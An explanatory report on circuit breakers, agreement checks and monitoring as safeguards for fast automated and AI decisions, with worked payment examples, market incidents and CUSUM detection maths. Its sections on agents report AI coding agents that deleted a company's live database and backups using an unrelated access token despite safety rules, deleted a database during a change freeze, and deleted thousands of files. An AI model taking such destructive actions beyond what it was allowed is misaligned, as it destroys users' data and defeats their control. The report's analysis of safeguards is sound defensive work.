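# Circuit breakers and ensemble validation as automated safeguards for high-stakes AI decisions

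## What circuit breakers and agreement checks are

A circuit breaker automatically halts or restricts a running system when a measured signal crosses a set limit. An agreement check, or ensemble validation, releases a decision only if enough separate models or sources agree on it. Engineers and regulators developed these safeguards before modern AI, for power lines, stock exchanges and aircraft. Researchers now propose them for AI systems that pay out money or recommend diagnoses faster than people can review the results.

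A circuit breaker stops or slows a system when a measure of the system's overall behaviour passes a limit the operator set in advance. This measure, called the trip signal, might be the money lost per minute, the rate of actions, or how far the system has moved from its normal behaviour. The breaker does not test whether a particular decision is right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines a circuit breaker as an automated halt that bounds the consequences of a failure. Its examples range from a cap on how fast one piece of software may act to a pause across a whole market. Some harm has usually happened by the time a breaker trips, because the signal has to move first.

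A circuit breaker can stop a system completely, but *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), also lists slowing down incoming requests, offering a reduced service and switching to a backup. In the guide's medical example, a system stops recommending diagnoses if the model's confidence drops below 85% or its error rate rises above 2%. Breakers for AI agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps) tend to count actions instead. The design in *AgentCity* (2026) freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls, or sends more than 120 messages on one part of a task. It stops the entire mission and brings in a person if there are more than three freezes within 20 minutes.

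An agreement check works on one decision at a time, before it takes effect. Several models each give a verdict on the same case, or software compares several sources, such as an invoice, a contract and a bank record. If enough verdicts or sources agree to satisfy the voting rule, the decision goes out; otherwise it waits.

Naik (2024), in *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, tried this on 78 question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated for India's civil service examination. Human experts judged 57 of them correct and 21 incorrect. Three models then answered each question without seeing one another's replies, and the system approved an item only when all three agreed. It approved 45 items, of which 2 were wrong, so the error rate fell from 27% in the full set to about 4% among approved items. It also held back 33 items, 14 of which were correct. (Naik's table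 lists 19 correct and 14 incorrect items held back, but those two numbers must be swapped for the correct items to total 57.) The sample is small and the models are now old. One of the three checkers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also the model whose 73% accuracy served as the baseline, so the three checks were probably not fully independent.

Unlike ordinary voting among models, an agreement check can decline to release any answer. The voting technique called self-consistency, for example, samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common answer, even when the vote is badly split. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which extends voting from single answers to whole agent workflows, names self-consistency as one of its precursors.

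The term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering, where it means a device that cuts the current when it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry. Unlike a fuse, it can be reused. Finance borrowed the term after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) recommended circuit breakers such as coordinated trading halts, and American exchanges adopted them in October 1988 to replace the improvised halts of the crash with planned ones. The closest precedent for agreement checks is in aviation. Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, have several computers and compare their results so that one faulty computer cannot steer the aircraft by itself.

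### The payment example

Suppose a large company lets an AI system release payments to its suppliers. The system releases 100,000 payments a day, and 100 of them are wrong because they go to the wrong account, are for the wrong amount, or settle an invoice that nobody should have paid. Each wrong payment costs the company $5,000. Holding a correct payment costs $50 in staff time and annoyed suppliers. The company has one anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual payments, and it flags 95% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. All of these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

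If the company simply holds every payment that the detector flags, it stops 95 of the 100 wrong ones. The other 5 are missed errors, harmful decisions that the safeguard lets through, and they cost $25,000. The detector also flags 999 of the 99,900 right payments. These are false halts, stops or holds when nothing was wrong, and they cost $49,950. The detector is still well worth having, because the company would lose $500,000 a day with no safeguard. But the staff have 1,094 held payments in their queue, and fewer than 9% of them are wrong. Because 999 of every 1,000 payments are fine, even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false halts than caught errors.

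Whole-system breakers produce false halts too. The market-wide breaker on American exchanges first tripped on 27 October 1997. A staff review published by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), whose members headed the Treasury and the main financial regulators, found "no prudential need" for the halt. Moving the threshold does not solve this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes choosing a threshold as a trade-off between false alarms, which erode users' trust and reduce what the agent can do unaided, and missed detections, which let harmful actions proceed.

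The same detector can also drive a breaker, which responds to the share of payments flagged rather than to individual payments. On an ordinary day the detector flags about 1.1% of payments. If a faulty update to the supplier database sends one payment in ten to the wrong account, that share jumps to about 10.4%. A breaker with its limit at 5% then trips and stops all payments, including the good ones, until somebody finds the fault. But the usual 100 wrong payments a day are already part of the 1.1%, so they would go on costing $500,000 a day without tripping the breaker. The Alan Turing Institute's guide similarly warns that gradual degradation can do cumulative damage while every metric stays inside its normal range.

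An agreement check, by contrast, examines every payment every day, so it can catch many of the 100 wrong payments on an ordinary day. On the day of the bad update, it still examines payments one at a time and cannot detect that the stream as a whole has gone wrong. If the fault lasts all day and the check misses 5% of wrong payments, as the detector does, 500 of the 10,000 wrong payments get through and the company loses $2.5 million, even though the check is performing exactly as specified.

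That is the case for running both, provided they tend to fail for different reasons. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large groups of AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that layers of defence are robust together if their failure modes are largely uncorrelated. The payment company could easily break this condition without noticing. If all its checkers look up account numbers in the corrupted database, they will agree on the wrong account, and a breaker that counts their disagreements won't trip.

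### What makes a decision high-stakes

The criteria should include more than the size of the possible harm. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report with authors from companies, universities and civil society, adds two: whether anyone can undo the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. The report classifies access to financial data and tasks that affect health as high-stakes, and scheduling as low-stakes. It lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible. Payments between companies fit Reid and colleagues' description of irreversibility, in which the sender cannot reverse a completed action alone and has to seek recourse "at human or legal speed".

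Speed turns a modest error into a large one. A company that makes 100,000 payments a day can survive a single wrong payment of $5,000. But its system releases about 69 payments a minute, and if one in ten goes astray at that size, the company loses roughly $35,000 a minute, most of it hard to recover. It therefore makes more sense to assess the stakes of the whole stream of payments than those of any one payment. More AI systems now handle streams of actions like this. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that tools which act directly, by editing files, running code or executing transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026.

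### Filters, approvals and kill switches

Several other controls are easily confused with circuit breakers and agreement checks. An output filter inspects the content of everything a model produces, usually with a single classifier, and blocks whatever falls into a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. In the payment example, a filter could block a transfer to a company under sanctions, but a well-formed transfer to the wrong supplier contains nothing forbidden. An agreement check could catch that transfer if at least one of the checkers had the right account number. Filters also show roughly what it costs to inspect everything. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the AI company Anthropic found that its filters against policy violations raised the cost of running a model by 23%, and later cut this to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and reserving the expensive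 analysis for the small share that looked risky. An agreement check with three large models on every payment would cost more.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses "circuit breaker" in a different sense, for a way of training a machine learning model. The training pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text (the patterns of activity inside the network) away from their original direction, while a second part of the training objective keeps those for ordinary text in place. If the trained model starts to give a harmful answer, its output turns into a refusal or nonsense. In one of the paper's tests on a small open model, the average success rate of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The rest of this report does not use the term in this sense, because the method changes the model itself and has no trip signal for an operator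 to set, nor does it halt a running system.

Both safeguards are supposed to make human approval of every decision unnecessary, or at least rarer. If a clerk needs 30 seconds for each payment, 100,000 payments take 833 hours, which is a day's work for 104 people. Each person would check 960 payments, of which about one would be wrong. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under such a load tend to become too trusting of the system and start to rubber-stamp repeated requests. Sending only the 1,094 flagged payments to a person cuts the work to a little over nine hours, but it would still be boring because 999 of those payments are false halts.

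Unlike a circuit breaker, which trips automatically, a kill switch needs a person to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and act. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems allocate the power to halt things, law professor Perez (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, and that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. The study's simplest example is an escalator at a station near Boston. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of it and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. A marked stop button was in plain view beside the riders, and pressing it required no permission or expertise.

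Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. The figure is rough because language models classified the incidents and a stop was not possible in every case. A breaker doesn't rely on a bystander to decide when to stop the system, because the evidence that justifies a stop is set in advance. Someone still has to choose that evidence and the limit, usually long before a fault occurs. If a fault doesn't affect the signal that trips the breaker, a person still has to notice it and stop the system.

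## Failures too fast for people to stop

People can stop many automated systems by hand, and if harm builds up slowly that may be enough. In a fast failure, harm accumulates faster than a person can notice it, understand it and act. A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

*loss before the halt = loss rate × (detection delay + time to stop) + effects of actions already under way*

The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm. The time to stop is the time from the alarm until the system stops acting, including any time people spend working out what is wrong. The last term covers actions that the system has already started and that nobody can recall.

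In the payment example, the bad update to the supplier database costs about $35,000 a minute. If staff notice after 30 minutes and take another 15 to shut the system down, the company loses about $1.6 million. A breaker that trips after two minutes and stops payments at once cuts this to about $70,000. If 300 approved payments are already in a batch that the company can't recall, and about 30 of them are wrong, they add $150,000 in either case. With the breaker in place, most of the remaining loss comes from that batch, so a faster alarm would save little. The formula also treats the loss rate as constant. If a fault spreads, later minutes cost more than early ones, so a quick halt saves more than an estimate based on the average rate.

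Requiring a person to approve every decision would prevent some of these losses, but it would slow the system to human speed. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, points out that speed is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. He proposes that people set limits instead of approving each decision. The system then acts at its own speed within those limits, and people revise the limits at the slower pace they need to make sense of changing conditions.

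Manheim considers the ordinary circuit breaker a cruder version of this idea because its limit is a rule of thumb. He contrasts it with a proposal for driverless cars, in which each car keeps enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. One can prove that cars will never collide if they all follow such rules. A limit on price movements has no such proof because it isn't based on a model of how the market works.

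### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trading records.

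At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when trading by others surged. The contract's price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

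At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic mechanism paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The mechanism is meant to prevent falling prices from setting off automatic sell orders that push prices down further (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4%.

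The timing is the best evidence that the pause helped. SEC (2010) slides for a meeting later that month state that the rebound "begins with" Stop Logic. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and so had an interest in the matter, went further and claimed that the pause ultimately led to the rally. A passage from the official report, quoted by the journalist Drum (2010), says only that selling pressure eased somewhat during the five seconds and that buying interest increased.

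Nobody can test whether prices would have rebounded that afternoon without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues describe buyers rushing in because prices had become attractive, and some of them might have bought without it. Stop Logic also pauses trading only after extreme price moves, when a rebound is more likely than usual.

The pause also did not end the selling that caused the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who were mainly selling that day sold between $500 million and $1 billion of contracts a minute around the bottom, and continued to sell heavily as the recovery began. The original sell program ran until 2:51, according to FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It is still reasonable to credit the pause with giving buyers time to return while no sale could push the price lower.

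The five-second pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. An advisory committee to the regulators later concluded that the pause had worked well on the day, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee's members thought five seconds could be too short after major news.

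### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software installation. The details come from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned the function on. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the function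 again. When customers' orders reached the server on 1 August, it sent out smaller orders for each one without stopping.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

An internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. The e-mails named the router and the disused function, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them.

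Senior staff noticed the unusual positions when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes went on understanding the problem and trying to stop it. The monitoring screen did not show each account's limits, and its figures lagged under heavy trading. Knight had no procedure for shutting down a malfunctioning router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

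Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If an automatic limit had stopped the router after one minute, the loss would have been roughly $10 million, or 2% of the actual figure, plus any losses from orders that had already reached the exchanges. The first minute probably cost less than this average, because the failed repair later spread the fault.

The Knight account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million position limit that could have served as a circuit breaker, but nothing connected it to the router. The final positions, bought and sold combined, came to about $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard stop at $2 million might have halted trading on harmless days too. But one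 of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when their losses grew too large.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an AI coding agent deleted the company's live customer database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

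PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a test environment, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane wrote in a post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, that he had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The volume held the live database and the backups. The episode took nine seconds, by Crane's account.

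Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that a single request carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered all the data.

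Crane had configured the agent with explicit safety rules, and Cursor had its own rules against destructive commands, but neither set prevented the deletion. The agent then produced a much-quoted "confession" listing the rules it had broken, though a model's explanation of its past actions is weak evidence of why it took them. A rule without an enforced limit also failed in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives.

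A breaker that counts actions would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took only one tool call. The design in *AgentCity*, for instance, freezes an agent after 40. Such a breaker could have helped in the incident described in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's files. If the report is right, the agent deleted about 466 files a second, so a limit of 100 deletions would have tripped after roughly a fifth of a second and saved more than 99% of the files.

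### When a circuit breaker helps

The argument for a circuit breaker has four premises:

- Harm grows with time, so an earlier halt prevents some of it.
- A signal appears while most of the harm is still to come.
- The halt reaches whatever is causing the harm.
- Stopping is less harmful than going on.

All four conditions held at Knight, which makes that case such a strong argument for circuit breakers. In other failures, one or more of the conditions do not hold.

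Fast detection limits harm that grows with time, but a single irreversible act does all its damage at once. The loss rate and the detection delay then no longer matter, and only a check before the act can help. In PocketOS's case, that check could have been a request for a person's confirmation, a second model's review, or a token without permission to delete. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. These now become final only after two days, which would have given Crane, who noticed within minutes, ample time to reverse the mistake. Legitimate deletions also take two days, which matters little for old data, but a similar delay would be intolerable for an urgent payment.

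**A signal appears early.** Slow errors can do great harm without producing a signal, as the 100 wrong payments on an ordinary day do. Suppose a lender's credit model has refused 20 creditworthy people a day since its first day of use, most of them from one part of a city. Because the error was there from the start, it causes no change in the approval rate. Repayment records don't reveal it either, because people who never received a loan can't repay one. After a year, the model has refused 7,300 creditworthy people. Halting it earlier would have helped many of them, but to find the error the lender would need an audit that compares similar applicants from different groups. Fast failures can also produce a signal late, as in the flash crash, when the pause came after 13 minutes of falling prices. How soon a signal can move, and how often it moves for no good reason, depends on what the breaker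 measures.

A circuit breaker can stop a failure without identifying the fault if it sits between every possible source of the fault and the outside world. Knight's technicians didn't know which server was faulty, and their guess made things worse. A stop between the router and the exchanges would have worked whichever server was at fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no adequate control at that point. The PocketOS agent, however, sent its request directly to Railway with a token it had found, bypassing the safeguards on Railway's website. Once Railway's system had accepted the request, switching off the agent would have changed nothing. A breaker for an agent therefore has to cover every route by which the agent can act, including unintended ones.

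**Stopping is less harmful than going on.** This was plainly true of Knight's router, since delaying a few hundred orders would have done much less harm than losing $10 million a minute. It is less clear for a system that controls something physical, such as a car in moving traffic, where an abrupt stop can cause an accident.

### Automated weapons that react to each other

Military planners face a similar but hypothetical problem, in which opposing automated systems escalate a conflict faster than commanders can intervene. Manheim draws on a warning from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, whose 2018 report on military technology compared human decision makers to riders on powerful beasts that they can barely assess.

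Suppose two countries each put an automated system in charge of air defence along their shared border. A drone strays off course, and one system classifies it as an attack and fires. The other country's system detects the shot and strikes the launcher. The first system treats the strike as confirmation of an attack and widens its response. Within minutes both sides have escalated further than either government wanted, and their commanders are still trying to find out what happened to the drone.

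The sequence resembles the flash crash, in which trading programs reacted to price moves that other programs had helped to cause. Harm would grow with time, and a sudden rise in the number of exchanges of fire could serve as a signal to halt. But the Chicago exchange could pause all E-mini trading at once because every E-mini trade went through its computers. No authority can do the same for two armies. A country can halt only its own system, which doesn't stop the other side's and may leave the country undefended under fire. Its commanders would have good reason to set the breaker's limit high or override it. Breakers that halted both sides would avoid this, but each government would have to trust that the other's would work and stay switched on.

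### Which AI agents need real-time detection

The Partnership on AI report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it acts, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the matter to a person. This definition covers both circuit breakers and checks on individual actions. The report argues for such monitoring because agents act directly on the world. A chatbot's bad advice does no damage until somebody follows it, whereas an agent can carry out its own mistake. In a task with many steps, an agent can also compound an early error by building on it.

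The report therefore concentrates on more autonomous agents, those at Levels 3 to 5 on its scale. The stakes and whether anyone can undo the action matter here, and so does the agent's design, because an agent with more freedom is more likely to fail in subtle or cascading ways.

Since no single control catches everything, the report recommends checks before an action, during execution and across steps. Only a check before the action could have blocked the PocketOS deletion itself. A limit enforced during execution would have suited the incident above involving 48,000 files. A monitor across steps might have detected that the PocketOS agent was using a token from an unrelated file, though it would have had only seconds to respond.

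The PocketOS case also shows a weakness in classifying agents by their assigned tasks. The agent was working in a test environment, which the report lists as reversible, so a company that judged risk by the task would have put it in the safer category. But the agent's token also gave it access to the live system. It makes more sense to classify an agent by the most destructive action permitted by any credential it can reach, even if nobody expects it to use that credential.

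The report warns that monitoring at this level can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures. It leaves open whether companies will have enough commercial or regulatory reason to pay for this monitoring.

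## What a circuit breaker measures

A circuit breaker responds only to its trip signal, so the choice of signal determines which faults it can stop and how much damage they do first. The simplest breakers compare one number, such as the money lost today, with a fixed limit. Others use a learned model of normal behaviour and trip when behaviour departs from it. The most sensitive add up weak evidence over many observations. More elaborate signals can catch smaller faults, but they rely on more assumptions about what is normal.

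### Fixed limits

A fixed limit can apply to the size of one action, to a running loss or to the rate of some event. The payment company could block any payment above $1 million, or stop the system if it loses $50,000 in a day or sends more than 200 payments in a minute. Staff can understand these limits easily, and software can enforce each one with a single comparison.

A circuit breaker does not trip on errors that stay within its limits. After the bad update to the supplier database, payments go out in ordinary amounts and at the ordinary rate, so limits on size and rate would not trip. A loss limit would trip only if the company learned of its losses at once, and the company may not hear of a misdirected payment until the supplier complains weeks later. Knight Capital, by contrast, could have calculated its unwanted holdings from its own trades within seconds.

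The market-wide circuit breaker on American exchanges compares the S&P 500's fall since the previous day's close with fixed limits. According to the SEC, a fall of 7% or 13% between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and each of these levels can trigger a halt only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. These rules began as a pilot, which the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) made permanent on the New York exchange.

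Posner's *New Market-Wide Circuit-Breaker Proposal* gives the earlier, looser limits as 10%, 20% and 30%, with halts of 30 minutes to two hours for falls that did not close the market. The flash crash of May 2010 never reached the 10% level, so the market-wide breaker did not trip. The breaker tripped four times at the newer 7% level in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

A fixed limit can also go out of date. In the 1997 halt, which the regulators' staff later judged unnecessary, the limit was a number of points on the Dow Jones index. Share prices had risen so much since the exchanges introduced breakers that a fall of 550 points no longer amounted to a crisis. The exchanges now use percentages and recalculate the matching number of points every day. But they also measure each day's fall separately, so the market could fall 6% a day for three days, or 17% in all, without a halt.

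A separate rule covers single shares over much shorter periods. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes the version the SEC first approved, which blocked trades outside a price band based on the previous five minutes. The band was 5% for shares in two indexes of large companies, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and 10% for most others. It was twice as wide around the market's opening and closing. The rule kept a five-minute trading pause for cases where the price really had moved.

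The band checks each trade before it happens, so it could have blocked many of the trades at absurd prices during the flash crash. It is much less useful against a steady slide. A share that lost 4% every five minutes would be down 39% after an hour without leaving a 5% band.

The designer also has to choose the period over which to count when the limit is on a rate. Suppose the payment company halts the system when the detector flags more than 5% of recent payments. If the breaker counts in blocks of 100, chance alone will put more than five flags in a block nearly once a day. If it counts over the last 1,000 payments, false halts almost disappear, but the breaker takes about 210 payments, or three minutes, to trip when the flagged share suddenly jumps to 20%.

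### Where a limit gets its authority

Designers can often set a limit without knowing what it guarantees. Manheim classifies limits by how well their designers understand the system. Provable limits, such as the rule that keeps driverless cars far enough apart to stop, require full knowledge of how the system behaves.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second. The car in front can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 56 metres to stop. The car behind travels 15 metres before it reacts, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs another 75 metres. A gap of 34 metres therefore guarantees that it won't hit the car in front. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the machine learning model that drives the car, as long as something enforces the gap. But the guarantee fails if any of these assumptions is wrong, for instance if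 a wet road lengthens the second car's stopping distance.

The payment company could set a provable limit on losses by giving the system its own bank account, with no overdraft and only enough money for an hour of payments. No fault could then lose more than the balance through that account. The limit does not show whether the payments are right, and the company would need to top up the account every hour.

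Manheim uses the term "heuristic" for rules of thumb such as the limits on market falls. A practical advantage of such limits is that a regulator can add them to a system that nobody fully understands.

Manheim proposes what he calls a dynamic safety envelope, in which software enforces limits that people revise. His example is a system that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from live data. An opponent could post messages designed to corrupt its training, so that it starts banning accounts the opponent chooses.

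In Manheim's scheme, a separate program checks whether the overall pattern of bot behaviour has changed. If it has, the system either stops for a review or keeps running but excludes the new data from its training until someone has reviewed it. The reviewers can compare the change with other data sources to find out whether it is an attack or part of a wider shift.

Manheim suggests that an industry consortium or a government regulator could set the envelope instead of the company that runs the system. He calls the approach a stop-gap and wrote in 2018 that he knew of no existing system of this kind. The approach depends heavily on the program that detects changes, because people will review only what that program flags.

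### Departures from normal behaviour

An anomaly detector checks how far a quantity is from normal, rather than checking the quantity against a fixed limit. Suppose payments to one supplier average $5,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $500. A limit of two standard deviations above the average flags anything over $6,000. The same rule gives a different limit for a supplier whose payments average $200,000, so nobody has to set each supplier's limit by hand. If the amounts follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary payments will exceed the limit by chance. Practical detectors combine many measures, such as the time of day and the age of the receiving account.

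This approach doesn't require anyone to anticipate the fault. However, it can flag a correct but unusual payment, such as a company's annual insurance premium, and miss a wrong one that looks normal, such as a second payment of a regular invoice. A detector can also learn a fault as normal behaviour if the fault was already in the training data, as with the lender whose model had refused creditworthy people since its first day.

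*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes such a monitor for AI agents. It learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no written rules or examples of failure. A fixed formula converts text into numbers, and the monitor fits ridge regression, a simple form of linear prediction, to the healthy runs in 1.7 seconds. It then measures how surprising each new step is.

Checking a step takes about 200 microseconds, so 100,000 steps would need 20 seconds of computing. Other designs need much more. AgentForesight, for example, has a language model with 7 billion parameters audit the run so far at each point. Fast checks make it practical to monitor every step, but their speed doesn't show that they catch as many failures as the slower designs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* makes no head-to-head claim against its rivals, because the agents, tasks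 and failures differ between studies.

Learning only from healthy runs also requires someone to decide which runs were healthy. This is easy when a task has a clear result, such as a program that passes its tests. It is harder when an agent reaches the right answer in a way nobody would have approved, such as using a password it was not supposed to have.

One surprising step is weak evidence of a fault, because an agent that is working properly often does something slightly odd. A breaker that tripped on every odd step would be useless, but if it tripped only on extreme steps, it would miss a long series of mildly odd ones. The monitor therefore adds up the surprise over successive steps, using a method much older than AI.

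### Detecting a change over a sequence

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It keeps a running score of the evidence that something has changed. After each observation, the test compares how likely that observation would be during a fault with how likely it would be normally:

*L = ln(probability during a fault ÷ probability when all is normal)*

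This quantity is the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive if the observation fits a fault better and negative if it fits normal behaviour better. The test adds it to the score but never lets the score fall below zero:

*new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + L)*

The breaker trips when the score reaches a height *h*, which the designer chooses.

In the payment example, the detector normally flags 1.1% of payments. Suppose the company wants to catch a fault that raises this share to 20%. Each flagged payment adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.011), or 2.90, to the score, and each unflagged payment adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.989), or −0.21. About 14 unflagged payments cancel out one flag, and since flags normally arrive about once in every 91 payments, the score is usually zero. During the fault, the score rises by an average of 0.41 per payment.

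Without the reset at zero, an ordinary day of 100,000 payments would push the score down to about −17,800. If a fault began the next morning, the score would take more than 43,000 payments, or over ten hours, just to climb back to zero.

Two results help in choosing *h*. If the observations are independent and the normal probabilities are right, the average time to a false alarm is at least *e^h* observations. The average detection delay is roughly *h* divided by the information per observation, the average amount each observation adds to the score during the fault (here 0.41). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to text from language models, notes that any detector's delay has a theoretical lower bound. CUSUM approaches this bound as false alarms become rarer.

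To allow at most one false alarm a year on average, the company needs *e^h* to equal 36.5 million payments, so *h* is 17.4. Dividing *h* by 0.41 gives a delay of about 42 payments. The table repeats the calculation for other targets. The losses are calculated by assuming that a flagged share of 20% means about one payment in five is wrong, and that each wrong payment costs $5,000.

| Average time between false alarms (at least) | Height *h* | Delay in payments | Delay in seconds | Loss before the alarm |
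|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 14.9 | 36 | 31 | $37,000 |
| One year | 17.4 | 42 | 37 | $43,000 |
| Ten years | 19.7 | 48 | 42 | $49,000 |
| A century | 22.0 | 54 | 46 | $54,000 |

The time between false halts grows exponentially with *h*, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so making false halts rarer costs little here. Making them ten times rarer always adds 2.3 to *h*. In this example that means five or six more payments, or about $5,700, which the company pays only when there is a real fault. A company that finds false halts at all disruptive should therefore choose a high limit.

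The added delay depends on how strongly each observation points to the fault. The bad update from the earlier example raised the flagged share to 10.4%. A test designed for that change gains only about 0.15 per payment, so with one false alarm a year it takes 120 payments, or a little under two minutes, to detect the change. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms then adds about 16 payments to the delay instead of six.

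### When the calculation fails

The figures above assume a sudden change of a known size. Suppose instead that a fault develops gradually and the flagged share reaches only 3%. About 2,100 payments a day are wrong, over 20 times the usual number. But the score of the test designed for 20% tends to fall, because the unflagged payments subtract more than the flagged ones add. The score tends to rise only if the flagged share exceeds 6.8%. Below that, the breaker trips only when enough flags happen to come close together, which at 3% takes more than a day and a half on average. By then the company has lost over $15 million.

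A test designed for a rise to 3% would detect the same fault after about 1,500 payments, or 22 minutes. It would detect the sudden jump to 20% after about 94 payments, compared with 42 for the specialised test. This delay of less than a minute on large faults is small compared with the day and a half saved on moderate ones. The company should therefore design its test for the smallest fault that justifies a halt, or run several tests side by side and allow for their combined false alarms.

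Mistakes about normal behaviour can do as much damage. Suppose the detector flags 2% of payments at the end of each month, when many unusual invoices fall due, but the company designed its test around 1.1%. The guaranteed average time between false alarms falls from a year to less than two and a half days. The exponential relationship that made it easy to keep false alarms rare also means that a small error in the normal rate has a huge effect on their frequency.

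Flags also tend to arrive in bunches. Seven in a row are enough to raise the score from zero to above 17.4. If the payments were independent, this would almost never happen by chance. But if a supplier changes its bank and then submits seven invoices together, the detector may flag all of them for the same harmless reason. The test would then count one piece of evidence seven times and stop the whole system. Grouping payments by supplier before scoring them would help, though it could slow detection when a supplier's account number is wrong.

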